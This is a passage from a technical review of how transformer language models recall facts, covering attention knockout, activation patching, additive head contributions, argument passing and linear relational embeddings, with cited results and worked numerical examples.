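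Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, measured when the model has finished the work at the name that a given answer requires. They took the name's vectors after some layer and copied them into all later layers, so that nothing further could happen there. Then they looked for the earliest layer at which the model still gave the right answer. Across 2,000 CounterFact prompts per model, this was on average layer 4.6 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen3 8B, although some facts needed 15 or even 20 layers. (A later section covers their finding that the model can skip some of the layers before that point.)

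These figures are much lower than layer 40 of 48, where the attributes rate was high in GPT-2 XL. Both the models and the tests differ. The attributes rate counts all related words that the output vectors can detect at the name position. Freezing the vectors only tests whether the rest of the network can still produce one particular answer. A vector from layer 5 could pass this test even if the output vectors can't detect "physicist" in it, as long as later heads can convert its contents into that answer.

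### Relation information at the final position

The evidence for the second step comes from attention knockout. When Geva and colleagues blocked the final position from attending to the name, the probability of the answer fell most if the block was in the middle and upper layers. Blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation, reduced the probability by 35 to 45 percent, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. Blocking the relation words in just one layer of GPT-2 XL had no significant effect, so the information about the relation probably arrives over several layers. When they blocked all but one token of the name, the prediction usually survived if the visible token was the last one. Otherwise, its probability typically fell by 50 to 100 percent.

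Knockout shows when the final position depends on certain words, but not what its vector contains afterwards. Wang, Whyte and Xu (2024), in *Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, studied that vector in Mistral-7B-Instruct, with 22 relations and prompts such as "Given France, the capital of this country is". They used causal tracing, adding noise to either the name or the relation words and then restoring the final position's original vector. Up to layer 3, restoring the vector helped in neither case. From layer 4 to 15, it recovered the answer when the noise was on the relation words but not when it was on the name. From layer 16 on, it recovered the answer in both cases. Llama 2 7B had the same three phases, but the second didn't begin until layer 9.

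They also applied the logit lens at the final position to a prompt about which sport the baseball player Roberto Clemente played. At layer 16, the top words included "football", "basketball", "tennis" and "cricket". At layer 27, "baseball" came first. The model apparently determined the type of answer before it used the information about Clemente.

If the middle layers hold only the relation, their vectors should also work with another subject. Wang and colleagues tested this by copying the final position's vectors, in every layer up to a chosen cutoff, from one prompt into another with a different subject and relation. For instance, they copied the vectors from a prompt about the colour of milk into one about the taste of blueberries and checked whether the model answered "blue". With athletes and sports, a cutoff between layers 9 and 17 made the model name the second athlete's sport in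 82.3 percent of cases and the first athlete's in 2.9 percent. With a cutoff between layers 18 and 32, these figures were 5.3 and 88.3 percent. Results were similar for people and their instruments.

The exceptions were past tenses and comparatives, for which the subject's effect appeared at the final position earlier than the relation's. When the relation came before the name in the prompt, as in "Tell me that the capital of France is", the relation still took effect first, but the gap was less clear. Wang and colleagues suggest this may have to do with how attention depends on position.

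### Measuring the gap

Agarwal measured the delay between relation and entity in four models by patching the final position's vector from a donor prompt into a receiver prompt. For example, the receiver might be "The capital of France is". If the donor is "The official language of France is" and the answer changes from "Paris" to "French", the patch has transferred the relation. If the donor is "The capital of Japan is" and the answer changes to "Tokyo", it has transferred the entity. Agarwal tested every second layer and defined the onset as the first tested layer where the success rate exceeded 0.4 and stayed above 0.4 at the next tested layer.

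| Model | Layers | Relation onset | Entity onset | Gap (share of depth) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 6 | 18 | 12 (43%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 10 | 20 | 10 (31%) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 16 | 32 | 16 (44%) |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 14 | 24 | 10 (31%) |

The relation came first at every threshold from 0.2 to 0.5, but the size of the gap depended on the threshold. At 0.5, the gap was only 4 to 10 layers.

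In this test, the answer "French" could mean that the patch transferred either the relation "official language" or the donor's finished answer. Agarwal therefore also used "The official language of Japan is" as a donor. Transferring the finished answer would then produce "Japanese", while transferring only the relation would still produce "French". At the middle layer where the effect was strongest, the models applied the new relation to the old entity in 79 to 86 percent of cases and copied the donor's answer in at most 11 percent. In late layers, "Japanese" became the more common answer.

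The late layers are harder to interpret because the patch replaces the whole vector. The answer "Japanese" could come from a vector that holds both "Japan" and "official language", or from one that already holds the attribute. Only the second matches the staged account, in which heads deliver the attribute itself. In some late layers, donors from unrelated prompts also overwrote the answer in 92 to 97 percent of cases. This suggests that the vector largely determines the output by then, but it doesn't show when the attribute first appears in the vector.

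The study is a workshop paper by a single author, and its prompts are short and uniform. Of its 171 items, 66 are about countries, 12 are about chemical elements, and none are about people. The other 93 ask for opposites and word forms, such as the plural of "cat". All the templates name the relation before the entity, and Wang and colleagues found a less clear gap with that order. The items also include past tenses and comparatives, where Wang and colleagues saw the subject take effect first. Agarwal averages the onsets over several kinds of prompts, so they do not show whether this exception also occurs in his models.

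Agarwal also patched the vector at the entity's position, and describes the delay as a matter of routing rather than knowledge. In the first layers, these patches do little more than change the word in the prompt, so their early success does not show that the model has already retrieved any attributes. The late-layer patches are more informative. They changed the answer in only 2 to 4 percent of cases, which suggests that the final position had already received the information needed for the answer.

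### Which attention contributions carry the relation

One can write the contribution of attention head $h$ at the final position $N$ as

$$a_N^{h} = \sum_{j \le N} \alpha_{Nj}^{h}\; x_j W^{h}$$

where $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$ as it enters the layer, $\alpha_{Nj}^{h}$ is the attention weight on that position, and $W^{h}$ is the head's own matrix. Because this is a sum over positions, it splits exactly into one part for each word in the prompt.

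Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, trained linear probes on such contributions in three Llama models and one Qwen model, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They gave each model a sentence with both entities blanked out and prompted it to fill in the blanks. They probed the position just before the model wrote the second entity. The probe had to distinguish five relations after training on five examples of each, so guessing would give 20 percent accuracy.

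The probe's accuracy was 90 to 91 percent when it received the separate contributions of all heads, and 75 to 87 percent when it received the combined attention output. When it received only what the heads had read from the last token of the first entity, accuracy fell to about 65 percent, or 60 percent if the contributions were added together. Most of the relation signal therefore comes from words other than the name, as the staged account predicts. The probe still does much better than chance with contributions from the name alone. One reason may be that the entity limits the possible relations, since a bridge is more likely than a person to cross a river.

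The advantage of separate heads depends on the amount of training data. With one example per relation, the combined output did better, at 59 to 66 percent compared to 38 to 43 percent for separate heads. Scores also varied widely between relations. In a harder test with 16 relations, the probe for Llama-3.1-8B reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 99 percent for a star's constellation but only 40 percent for "part of". Spouse, mother and child were all below 50 percent. The test did not include profession, but military rank, a similar relation, scored 81 percent. Popovič and Färber found that relations with a wide range of possible answers tended to do worse, but could not determine why. They also note that their head and word scores explain the probe's decision, not the model's own computation.

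### Extraction by attention

To test the last step, Geva and colleagues took the total attention output of each layer at the final position and scored it against all output vectors. They counted an extraction event if the highest-scoring token was the one the model eventually predicted. At least one layer produced such an event for 68.2 percent of the queries in GPT-2 XL and 76.7 percent in GPT-J. In the same test, MLP outputs produced extraction events less often, for 31.3 percent of the queries in GPT-2 XL and 41 percent in GPT-J.

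In GPT-2 XL, blocking attention to the name reduced the extraction rate from 68.2 to 30.2 percent, and blocking attention to all the other words reduced it to 31.5 percent. Extraction therefore depends on both the subject and the relation. Some extractions may have survived without access to the name because information had already passed from it to other words. For some relations, a common answer such as "football" could also rank first without any information about the athlete.

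The answer's rank improved from an average of 999.5 at the name position to 1 in the attention output, so heads do not simply forward the top word from that position. Enrichment matters for this improvement, since the extraction rate fell by up to half when later heads received the name's vectors from an early layer of GPT-2 XL. Using early vectors for the other words had a weaker effect.

In the formula for a head's contribution, the attention weight scales everything the head reads from a position, so the weight alone cannot favour "physicist" over "Warsaw" when both are part of the same vector. But different heads have different matrices, so the relation can select an attribute by changing how strongly each head attends to the name. Suppose the vector for "Marie Curie" has entries of 2 for both "physicist" and "Warsaw". Head A's matrix keeps only the first entry, and head B's keeps only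 the second.

| Prompt | A's weight on the name | B's weight on the name | Added to "physicist" | Added to "Warsaw" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Marie Curie worked as a" | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| "Marie Curie was born in" | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.8 |

The vector at the name position is the same in both prompts, but the heads' attention weights differ because each head computes them from the vector at the final position, which by then contains the relation. The selection is only partial, since "Warsaw" still gains a little in the first prompt.

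Heads in real models can store associations between words as well as pass on part of a vector. Geva and colleagues multiplied each head's matrix by the token vectors to see which output words it associates with which input tokens. For 30.2 percent of extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3 percent in GPT-J, a head had the answer among its ten strongest associations for one of the name's tokens. One head, for example, linked the last part of the baseball player Barry Zito's name to "pitcher". In GPT-2 XL, 150 heads had such matches, mostly between layers 24 and 45.

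Such a head could produce "pitcher" from the token alone, without enrichment. In these cases, the staged account does not cleanly separate storage from extraction, because heads may supply part of the fact they extract. Some associations are closer to guesses based on the name. For example, one head linked "Hiro" to "Japanese" and "Sven" to "Swedish", "Norwegian" and "Danish". The analysis is also approximate because it uses the tokens' input vectors, whereas the heads process vectors that earlier layers have changed.

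### The Curie prompt, layer by layer

Suppose a model with 32 layers receives the prompt "Given Marie Curie, the profession of this person is". The layer ranges below combine the results for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-7B, so they are approximate.

In the first few layers, attention heads move information from "Marie" and "Cur" to the last token of the name, and MLP layers start to add what the model associates with this person. By about layer 5, the vector there may already contain enough information for the model to answer correctly. Later layers can still add related words such as "radium", "Nobel" and "Warsaw", whatever the prompt asks next.

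From about layer 4 to layer 15, the final position gathers information from "profession" and the words around it. The logit lens might now show "teacher", "painter" and "lawyer", much as it showed a range of sports for Roberto Clemente. If a researcher copied the final position's vectors from these layers into a prompt about Frida Kahlo's birthplace, the model should answer "painter".

From about layer 16, heads that respond to the relation attend strongly to the name position and add "physicist" to the final position. Towards the last layers, replacing the vector at the name should no longer affect the answer much.

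"Warsaw" should gain little at the final position. The extraction test cannot confirm this, because it records only whether the right answer ranked first, not which other attributes rose with it. Some heads may read from the name regardless of the relation, which would also raise "Warsaw". The additive account addresses this possibility. It may also help explain the 23 to 32 percent of queries for which no single layer's attention output ranked the answer first, if several weaker contributions add up to the answer.

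## The view that the answer is a sum of partial contributions

In the staged account, attention heads pick "physicist" out of all the information at the name's position. In the additive account, the components can be less precise, because those that respond to the name and those that respond to the relation both raise the score of "physicist". Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) developed this account in *Summing Up The Facts*, mainly on Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters.

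They call recall additive when several components each raise the score of the correct answer, these components differ in which other words they raise, and the correct answer has the highest total score even if it is not every component's top word.

Their dataset contains 106 handwritten prompts, such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", covering ten relations. These include sport, country, capital city and university, but not profession. The team kept only prompts for which the correct answer was among the model's ten highest-scoring tokens, and the correct answer usually ranked first. For each prompt, they compiled two lists of wrong answers, one of other attributes of the subject, such as "NBA", and one of other possible answers to the relation, such as "tennis".

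### Splitting a head's contribution by its source

Chughtai and colleagues applied direct logit attribution separately to what each head reads from the name and what it reads from the relation words:

$$a_N^{h} \cdot u_t = \sum_{j \in \text{name}} \alpha_{Nj}^{h}\,(x_j W^{h}) \cdot u_t \;+ \sum_{j \in \text{relation}} \alpha_{Nj}^{h}\,(x_j W^{h}) \cdot u_t \;+\; \text{rest}$$

The first sum is what the head adds to token $t$ by reading from the name, and the second is what it adds by reading from the relation words. Chughtai and colleagues averaged each sum for the correct answer over all prompts with the same relation. If the first average is more than ten times the second, they call the head a subject head for that relation. If the second is more than ten times the first, it is a relation head. All other heads are mixed heads. They acknowledge that these boundaries are somewhat arbitrary.

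Subject heads raise the scores of the named entity's attributes, whatever the prompt asks. When the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head for sport still raises the score of "basketball", which the team calls a misfire. Each head specializes in a few categories. One of the sport heads produced "basketball" from Michael Jordan's vector and "tennis" from Roger Federer's, but nothing about sport from Stephen Hawking's. It produced "fight" from the Colosseum's vector.

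Relation heads raise many possible answers, whoever the prompt names. For "plays the sport of", the top relation head raised "soccer", "tennis" and "cricket", but also "roles" and "violin", which people can play. To check whether such heads use the name indirectly, the team swapped the outputs of the five strongest between prompts about different athletes. On average, this did not make the model worse at naming the sport.

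Mixed heads read from both the name and the relation words. In the Michael Jordan prompt, one of them added 0.40 to "basketball" from the name and 1.03 from the relation words. The relation words alone contributed more to "games" (1.08) than to "basketball", but the head's total was higher for "basketball" (1.43) than for "games" (1.35).

Much like relation heads, MLP layers at the final position raise the scores of many answers of the right type without favouring the correct one. For a prompt about the Eiffel Tower's country, the three tokens they raised most were "Niger", "Burk" (the start of Burkina Faso) and "Georgia".

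The table gives each group's share of the correct answer's score across the dataset. For three relations, it also lists how much the model's loss increased when the team removed each group's direct contribution to the output. The loss rises as the model gives less probability to the correct answer.

| Components | Share of score | Loss increase: sport | Loss increase: landmark's country | Loss increase: university |
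|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 18% | 17% | 250% | 128% |
| Relation heads | 24% | 254% | 710% | 503% |
| Mixed heads | 27% | 346% | 375% | 79% |
| MLP layers | 30% | 483% | 207% | 714% |

The shares leave out several components that lower the correct answer's score. They also don't measure how well a group separates the correct answer from its competitors. The MLP layers supply the largest share, but they raise the scores of other countries at least as much as France's, so they help the model answer with a country without helping it pick the right one. Removing subject heads barely affected the sport prompts, probably because mixed heads also read from the athlete's name.

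The team found the same three types of heads in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9b, which they checked only for sports and countries.

### A worked sum, and the errors it predicts

Suppose a model receives the prompt "Marie Curie worked as a" and its components add the following invented scores.

| Components | "physicist" | "Poland" | "painter" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Relation heads | 2 | 0 | 2.5 |
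| Sum | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

"Physicist" is not the top word in either group, but it has the highest total score because it is the only one that gains from both. If these were the only three words, the softmax would give it a probability of 69 percent. With all scores twice as large, the probability would be 91 percent. Chughtai and colleagues suggest that this is why a model can work with imprecise components. The softmax magnifies differences between scores, so raising the scores of a few wrong words does little harm as long as the right word is clearly ahead.

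Suppose that the model associates Curie so strongly with Poland that the subject heads add 5 to "Poland" instead of 2.5. The totals are then 4 for "physicist", 5 for "Poland" and 2.5 for "painter", so the model answers "Poland", which is true of Curie but is not a profession. Selective extraction would make this error less likely, because heads that carry nationality would attend little to the name when the prompt asks for a profession. The additive account also predicts the opposite error, an answer of the right type that is false of the person. For a little-known physicist, the subject heads might add only 0.3 to "physicist", giving it a total of 2.3, and the model would answer "painter" instead.

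Pythia-2.8b's rankings show milder versions of both errors. When prompted for the sport of Tom Brady, an American football player, the model ranked "football" first, "golf" third and "quarterback" fifth. For the Eiffel Tower's country, it ranked "Belgium" second and "Paris" third, but "Paris" is weak evidence of an error because the model may store it together with "France". Since the dataset includes only prompts that the model answers more or less correctly, it can't show how often an unrequested attribute ranks first.

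A purely additive model would also fail in a way that no choice of scores can repair. Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and worked in Paris, and both cities are the right type of answer to either question. For a person $p$, let $D_p$ be the lead that the subject heads give Paris over Warsaw. For a relation $r$, let $E_r$ be the lead that the relation heads give Warsaw over Paris. The model prefers Warsaw if $E_r > D_p$ and Paris if $E_r < D_p$. To get both facts about Curie right, it needs

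$$E_{\text{born}} > D_{\text{Curie}} > E_{\text{worked}}$$

For someone who was born in Paris and worked in Warsaw, it needs

$$E_{\text{born}} < D_{\text{other}} < E_{\text{worked}}$$

The first line requires $E_{\text{born}}$ to be larger than $E_{\text{worked}}$, and the second requires it to be smaller. No set of scores satisfies both, so a model that answers correctly for both people must do something other than add independent contributions from the name and the relation. The prompts in *Summing Up The Facts* largely avoid this problem. The landmark prompts, for example, cover the city, the country and the continent, which call for different types of answers.

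### Does the additive account contradict the staged one?

In both accounts, the name position holds many attributes and attention heads carry them to the end of the prompt. In the staged account, the relation controls what the heads extract, while in the additive account, the relation words themselves supply a set of candidate answers.

The previous section's example had heads whose attention to the name varied with the relation. Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful of such heads, all for attributes related to countries. One attended more to the name when the prompt asked for a country or city. The team considers the mechanism relatively unimportant in their dataset.

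The extraction test that Geva and colleagues used can't distinguish the two accounts. It scores the combined attention output of a layer, so an answer may rank first because a subject head and a relation head in the same layer both raise its score. Blocking attention to either the name or the relation words would then reduce the extraction rate, as they observed.

Timing doesn't decide between the two accounts either. Selective extraction requires the relation to reach the final position before the attribute, as Wang and colleagues and Agarwal found for most relations. The additive account is compatible with this finding but does not predict it, because contributions to a sum can arrive in any order. *Paths Not Taken* (2025), a study of factual recall in several languages, found less separation in timing. Blocking the final position from attending to the subject or the relation words reduced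 performance in the same range of layers, 10 to 20, for both English and non-English prompts.

A result from Pythia-6.9b fits neither account neatly. One of the model's relation heads read only from the relation words, yet it raised "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. When Chughtai and colleagues stopped the relation words from attending to the name, the head raised the same sports for every athlete. Information about the athlete had therefore moved to the word "sport" before the head read from it, which is possible because the name comes first in these prompts. The split by source token thus shows where a head reads, not where the information originated. The team expects larger models to use more sophisticated mechanisms of this sort.

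The additive account therefore changes only the last stage of the staged account. Extraction is less selective than Geva and colleagues proposed, and part of the selection happens through addition at the final position. Subject heads raise the score of "Warsaw" even when the question is about Curie's profession, which conflicts directly with perfectly selective extraction.

### Passing on the name and applying the relation later

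Both accounts require the attribute to be already available at the name position. Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, describe a process without this requirement. Attention heads bring the name itself to the final position, where a later MLP layer turns it into the answer. Lv et al. compare this to a function such as get_capital(X), which takes "France" as its argument and returns "Paris".

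Their main experiment used 225 prompts such as "As we all know, the capital of France is" and GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11. According to the logit lens at the final position, the country became prominent at layer 9, and the capital overtook it at layer 10. Patching showed that two heads, one in each of these layers, contributed most to the correct answer. Both attended mainly to the country. The more strongly they did so, the more their output pointed towards the country's output vector, which suggests that they copy the country's name.

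To find out what the MLP layers add, Lv and colleagues approximated each layer's output $m$ as a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant vector:

$$m \approx b + \sum_h w_h a_h + w_r x$$

Here $a_h$ is the output of head $h$ in the same layer, $x$ is the residual stream as it enters the layer, and $b$ is the constant. In layer 10 the output $m$ was almost at right angles to the output vectors of both the country and the capital, so the logit lens detected neither in it. But the projection of $b$ onto the plane containing these two vectors pointed from the country towards the capital, with a cosine similarity of 0.946 (identical directions have a similarity of 1). In Llama-2-7B the similarity was 0.88 and 0.77 in the two layers where the team located this step. For a second relation, between a product and the company that developed it, the similarity in GPT-2 small was 0.64.

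These values are weaker evidence than they appear, since a random direction in a plane comes at least as close to the target as 0.946 about one time in ten. The constant is also the same for every country in the regression, so it can shift the output from countries towards capitals in general, but it cannot by itself choose Paris for France and Tokyo for Japan. The residual stream has to supply the information specific to each country. One source may be the important head in layer 9, whose matrix maps some countries directly to their capitals even when it receives only the country's input vector. The mechanism in GPT-2 small therefore looks partly additive, with one contribution that depends on the country and another that favours capitals.

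Given the prompt about England's capital, an MLP layer in OPT-1.3B, another open model, shifted the output away from "England" and towards "not" instead of "London". The word "not" is a safe way to continue the sentence.

Extraction and argument passing differ in where the fact enters the computation. For extraction, the vector at the name position must already contain "physicist", and a head carries it forward. For argument passing, that vector only has to identify Marie Curie, and weights acting at the final position link her to "physicist". Removing "physicist" from the name's vector while keeping her identity intact should therefore stop extraction but not argument passing, and disabling the later MLP layers at the final position should do the reverse. If a head's matrix turns "Curie" into "physicist", as the layer 9 head does for some capitals, the fact enters between the two positions.

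The logit lens results don't rule out extraction. A head could carry both the country and its capital, with the capital in a form the lens doesn't detect. The test is also harder to apply to people, because a name like "Marie Curie" is several tokens long and so has no single output vector.

Lv and colleagues also found that the terms GPT-2 small's last layer adds to the sum at the final position lower the correct answer's score. The layer's attention heads add frequent words such as "the" and "and", and its MLP pushes the output towards an average word. Counteracting both effects raised the probability of the correct capital from 5.5 to 25.9 percent.

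### Questions with several correct answers

Curie was a physicist and a chemist, so a model that lists her professions has to recall both and avoid naming the same one twice. It could use different heads to raise the score of a different answer at each step, or it could raise the scores of all the answers every time and then lower the scores of those it has already given. Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, tested these possibilities in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. They asked the models for three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor, and analyzed only lists in which all three answers were correct. This left about 70 percent of the countries but only 9 to 14 percent of the artists and actors.

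In the models' middle layers, attention mostly raised the score of the subject's own name at the final position. The MLP layers there then raised the scores of all three answers at every step, including those the model had already given. From about layer 28 of 32, attention to the earlier answers lowered their scores, and the MLP layers amplified the effect. For Curie, a model that works this way would raise the scores of "physicist" and "chemist" both times. If it answered "physicist" first, it would lower that score before giving its second answer.

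Yan and Jia used two methods to trace these effects to particular words. For attention, they split the output by source token, much as Chughtai and colleagues did, but combined all the heads in a layer. For the MLP layers, which can't read from other positions, they blocked the final position's attention to certain words and measured how the MLP outputs changed. Without access to the subject, the MLP layers raised the answers less. Earlier answers triggered their own suppression but also helped the MLP layers raise new answers.

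The model transfers the subject's name and the MLP layers then contribute, which resembles argument passing. It would count as argument passing only if the late MLP layers retrieve the answers from their weights. Yan and Jia caution that they can't tell whether these layers do this or amplify answers already in the residual stream. Extraction also seems to play a part for some relations. Around layer 25, attention to the country directly promoted the names of its cities, but this effect was much weaker for songs and films.

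They also checked whether different heads raise and lower the relevant words. Heads that often raised one of these words also tended to lower one often, and most heads did a moderate amount of both. Classifying heads by what they raise, as in the division into subject and relation heads, therefore describes only part of what they do.

### How components change roles during training

Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Time Course MechInterp*, studied when such specialization develops. They compared 40 training snapshots of the open model OLMo-7B with the finished model, using 160 facts on ten relations, including capital city, sport and film director. Their method starts from each token the model predicts and traces the computation backwards, keeping only connections whose contribution exceeds a threshold.

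They sorted the attention heads by how widely they contribute. General heads contribute to tokens throughout the sentence, and entity heads mainly to the subject and the answer. Relation-answer heads contribute to the answers across a whole relation, and fact-answer heads only to the answers of individual facts. These roles differ from Chughtai and colleagues' types, which depend on whether a head reads from the name or the relation words and on which wrong answers it raises.

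During training, the number of active heads rose from 113 to 423 out of 1,024. Among these, general heads increased from 94 at the first snapshot to 233 later, relation-answer heads from 8 to 78, and fact-answer heads from 11 to 99. General heads were the most stable. From one snapshot to the next, 95 percent kept their role, compared to 72 percent of relation-answer heads and 48 percent of fact-answer heads. Another 29 percent of fact-answer heads became inactive.

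Of the heads that were fact-answer heads in either the last snapshot or the finished model, only a fifth were fact-answer heads in both. However, Hakimi and colleagues took that snapshot after 838 billion training tokens, and the finished model had processed more than 2.5 trillion, so the change may have been gradual. MLP layers kept their roles more consistently, and most of them were general. But the study treated each MLP layer as a single unit, and a unit with thousands of neurons is likely to contribute to almost everything.

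The model learned some relations much earlier than others. It first reached 80 percent accuracy after 104 billion tokens on a group of relations whose answers are mostly places, and after 293 billion on relations whose answers are people's names. For names, the correct answer was often among the top ten before it reliably came first. There are far more than ten film directors, so a top ten that usually includes the right one must already depend on the film. The pattern therefore doesn't show a stage like the "hallucination" stage that Nichani and colleagues described, in which the model has learned which answers suit a relation but not yet which one belongs to the subject.

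## The view that an entity's attributes are linear parts of its representation

An attention head multiplies every vector it reads by the same matrix. If a head extracts "physicist" from the vector at Marie Curie's name, as in the staged account, that vector must contain her profession in a form that a matrix can read out. According to the linear account, for each of many relations, one matrix and one offset can read out any subject's attribute. Paccanaro and Hinton proposed a version without the offset in 2001, under the name linear relational embedding (LRE).

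### One matrix and one offset per relation

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, looked for such maps inside trained models, mainly GPT-J. They took the vector $s$ at the name position in an early or middle layer and the vector $o$ at the final position after the last layer. All the remaining attention and MLP layers lie between the two and together form a nonlinear function, $o = F(s)$. For one relation $r$, the LRE replaces this function with

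$$\mathrm{LRE}(s) = \beta W_r s + b_r$$

where $W_r$ is a matrix, $b_r$ is an offset and $\beta$ is a scaling factor, which is the same for all relations in a model.

Suppose vectors have only two entries, "physicist" has the output vector $(1, 0)$ and "painter" has $(0, 1)$. Marie Curie's vector is $(1, 2)$ and Frida Kahlo's is $(2, 1)$. The logit lens would get both professions wrong, because Curie's vector has the larger entry for "painter" and Kahlo's for "physicist". With $\beta = 1$, a single matrix and offset give the right answers:

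$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0\\2\end{pmatrix}$$

Without the offset, Kahlo's two scores would be equal. The map also works for some people it was not built for. For example, it sends a third person's vector, $(1, 3)$, to $(2, -1)$, which correctly identifies that person as another physicist.

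Hernandez and colleagues did not fit the matrix to a list of correct answers. They computed it from the model's Jacobian, a table of derivatives that records how fast each entry of $o$ changes as each entry of $s$ increases. Near one person's vector $s_0$, with Jacobian $J$, a first-order approximation gives

$$F(s) \approx F(s_0) + J(s - s_0) = J s + \big(F(s_0) - J s_0\big)$$

$J$ is the matrix and the bracketed term is the offset. The team averaged both over eight subjects. Each subject's prompt opened with the other seven as worked examples, which made the model more likely to continue with the requested attribute.

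If $F$ were exactly of this form, the Jacobian would be the same for every entity. In GPT-J, the averaged matrix underestimated how much the output changes from one entity to another. The actual change was about 2.5 times the predicted one for the sports of two athletes, and about 4.2 times for the capitals of two countries. Hernandez and colleagues attribute this to the normalization steps and correct for it with $\beta$, which they set to 2.25 for GPT-J.

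### Testing the maps on 47 relations

The first test, faithfulness, applies the map to new subjects and counts how often its top token matches the model's own. The second, causality, runs the map backwards. To change Curie's profession to Kahlo's, one computes

$$\Delta s = W_r^{\dagger}(o' - o)$$

where $o$ and $o'$ are the final vectors for Curie and Kahlo, and adds $\Delta s$ to Curie's vector at the name position. The edit succeeds if the model now answers "painter". $W_r^{\dagger}$ is a low-rank pseudoinverse, an approximate inverse that ignores directions in which $W_r$ has little effect. An ordinary inverse would amplify the noise in those directions.

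In the example, $o' - o$ is $(-1, 2)$ and $\Delta s$ is $(1, -1)$. Adding $\Delta s$ to Curie's vector gives Kahlo's. The edit replaces the whole person because the vectors have only two entries. GPT-J's vectors have 4,096, so an edit can leave most of a vector's content unchanged.

The dataset covers 47 relations and more than 10,000 facts. Twenty-six of the relations are factual, and the others concern common knowledge, word forms and stereotypes. Hernandez and colleagues tested only facts the model got right. For 48 percent of the relations, they found a map that reproduced the model's answers for most subjects. The table gives some GPT-J results.

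| Relation | Different answers in the dataset | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country's capital | 24 | 88% | 99% |
| Athlete's sport | 5 | 76% | 94% |
| Person's university | 69 | 64% | 91% |
| Person's occupation | 31 | 49% | 66% |
| Company's headquarters | 163 | 21% | 49% |
| Person's mother | 962 | 14% | 39% |
| Person's father | 968 | 7% | 28% |
| Company's chief executive | 287 | 6% | 31% |

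The figure for occupation is just under half. GPT-J correctly gave the occupation of only about 130 of the 821 people in the dataset, so the sample is fairly small. Three differently worded prompts gave similar figures, between 41 and 46 percent.

The worst results were for relations whose answers are names of people or companies. GPT-J could name the chief executives of dozens of companies, but no linear method matched more than 6 percent of its answers. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that a single layer can't encode so many possible answers linearly, and that the model may use several layers to encode them.

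Several comparisons support the claim that the successful maps extract attributes from an enriched vector. Maps computed from the name's input vector, before any layer had processed it, did much worse, as did adding a constant without a matrix. The successful maps did about as well on vectors from prompts that contained only the name, which suggests that the attributes are present before the model processes the question.

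For athletes and their sports, the maps worked from layer 7 to layer 17, after which faithfulness dropped sharply. The drop disappeared when the sport directly followed the name, without the words "plays the sport of". In a normal sentence, the upper layers at the name position have to predict the next word, "plays", and doing so may overwrite the athlete's attributes.

An attribute can sometimes be read from the entity's representation even when the model gives a different answer. Hernandez and colleagues repeated a false statement, such as "The capital city of England is Oslo", and let GPT-J complete it once more. The model gave the true answer in 2 percent of 11,891 such prompts. The LRE, applied to the last mention of the subject, ranked the true answer first in 54 percent.

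### What the matrix and the offset contribute

The offset is the same for every subject, so it cannot distinguish Curie from Kahlo. Xia and Kalita removed it in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025). For relations between word forms, such as singular and plural, the matrix alone matched GPT-J's answers 90 percent of the time, compared to 95 percent with the offset. For the other relations, which include facts about entities, faithfulness fell from 61 to 40 percent. A test in four other languages with Llama-7b showed a similar contrast. Removing the offset lowered the score from 68 to 56 percent on plurals and from 70 to 19 percent on the colours of things. Xia and Kalita did not test causality.

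In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) swapped parts of the maps for capitals and largest cities, using 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. The map for capitals gave the right answer for 12 countries, and the number stayed at 12 when its subject-dependent part, $\beta W_r s$, came from the map for largest cities. The opposite swap reduced the number of correct largest cities from 12 to 8. The offset alone gave no correct answers. For these relations, then, the offset mostly determines what kind of city is named, and the rest of the map determines the country.

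This looks much like the additive account, with one contribution from the relation and another from the subject. A sum can work here because no two countries share the same pair of cities, so the offset can favour cities that resemble capitals. A purely additive model fails when one person's birthplace is another's workplace and vice versa. An LRE could in principle handle that case too, because it can have a different matrix for each relation, whereas two maps that differ only in their offsets could not.

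Matrices also overlap across a wider range of relations. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. Three maps for gender stereotypes, one each for occupations, university degrees and character traits, were largely interchangeable, with scores around 65 percent. Relations that involve countries formed another such group. The same pattern appeared in GPT-J, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-NeoX. Christ and colleagues conclude that a map extracts a general property, such as gender or country, rather than one specific relation. The map for a word's first letter also worked on superlatives, but simply because many superlatives begin with the same token as the adjective.

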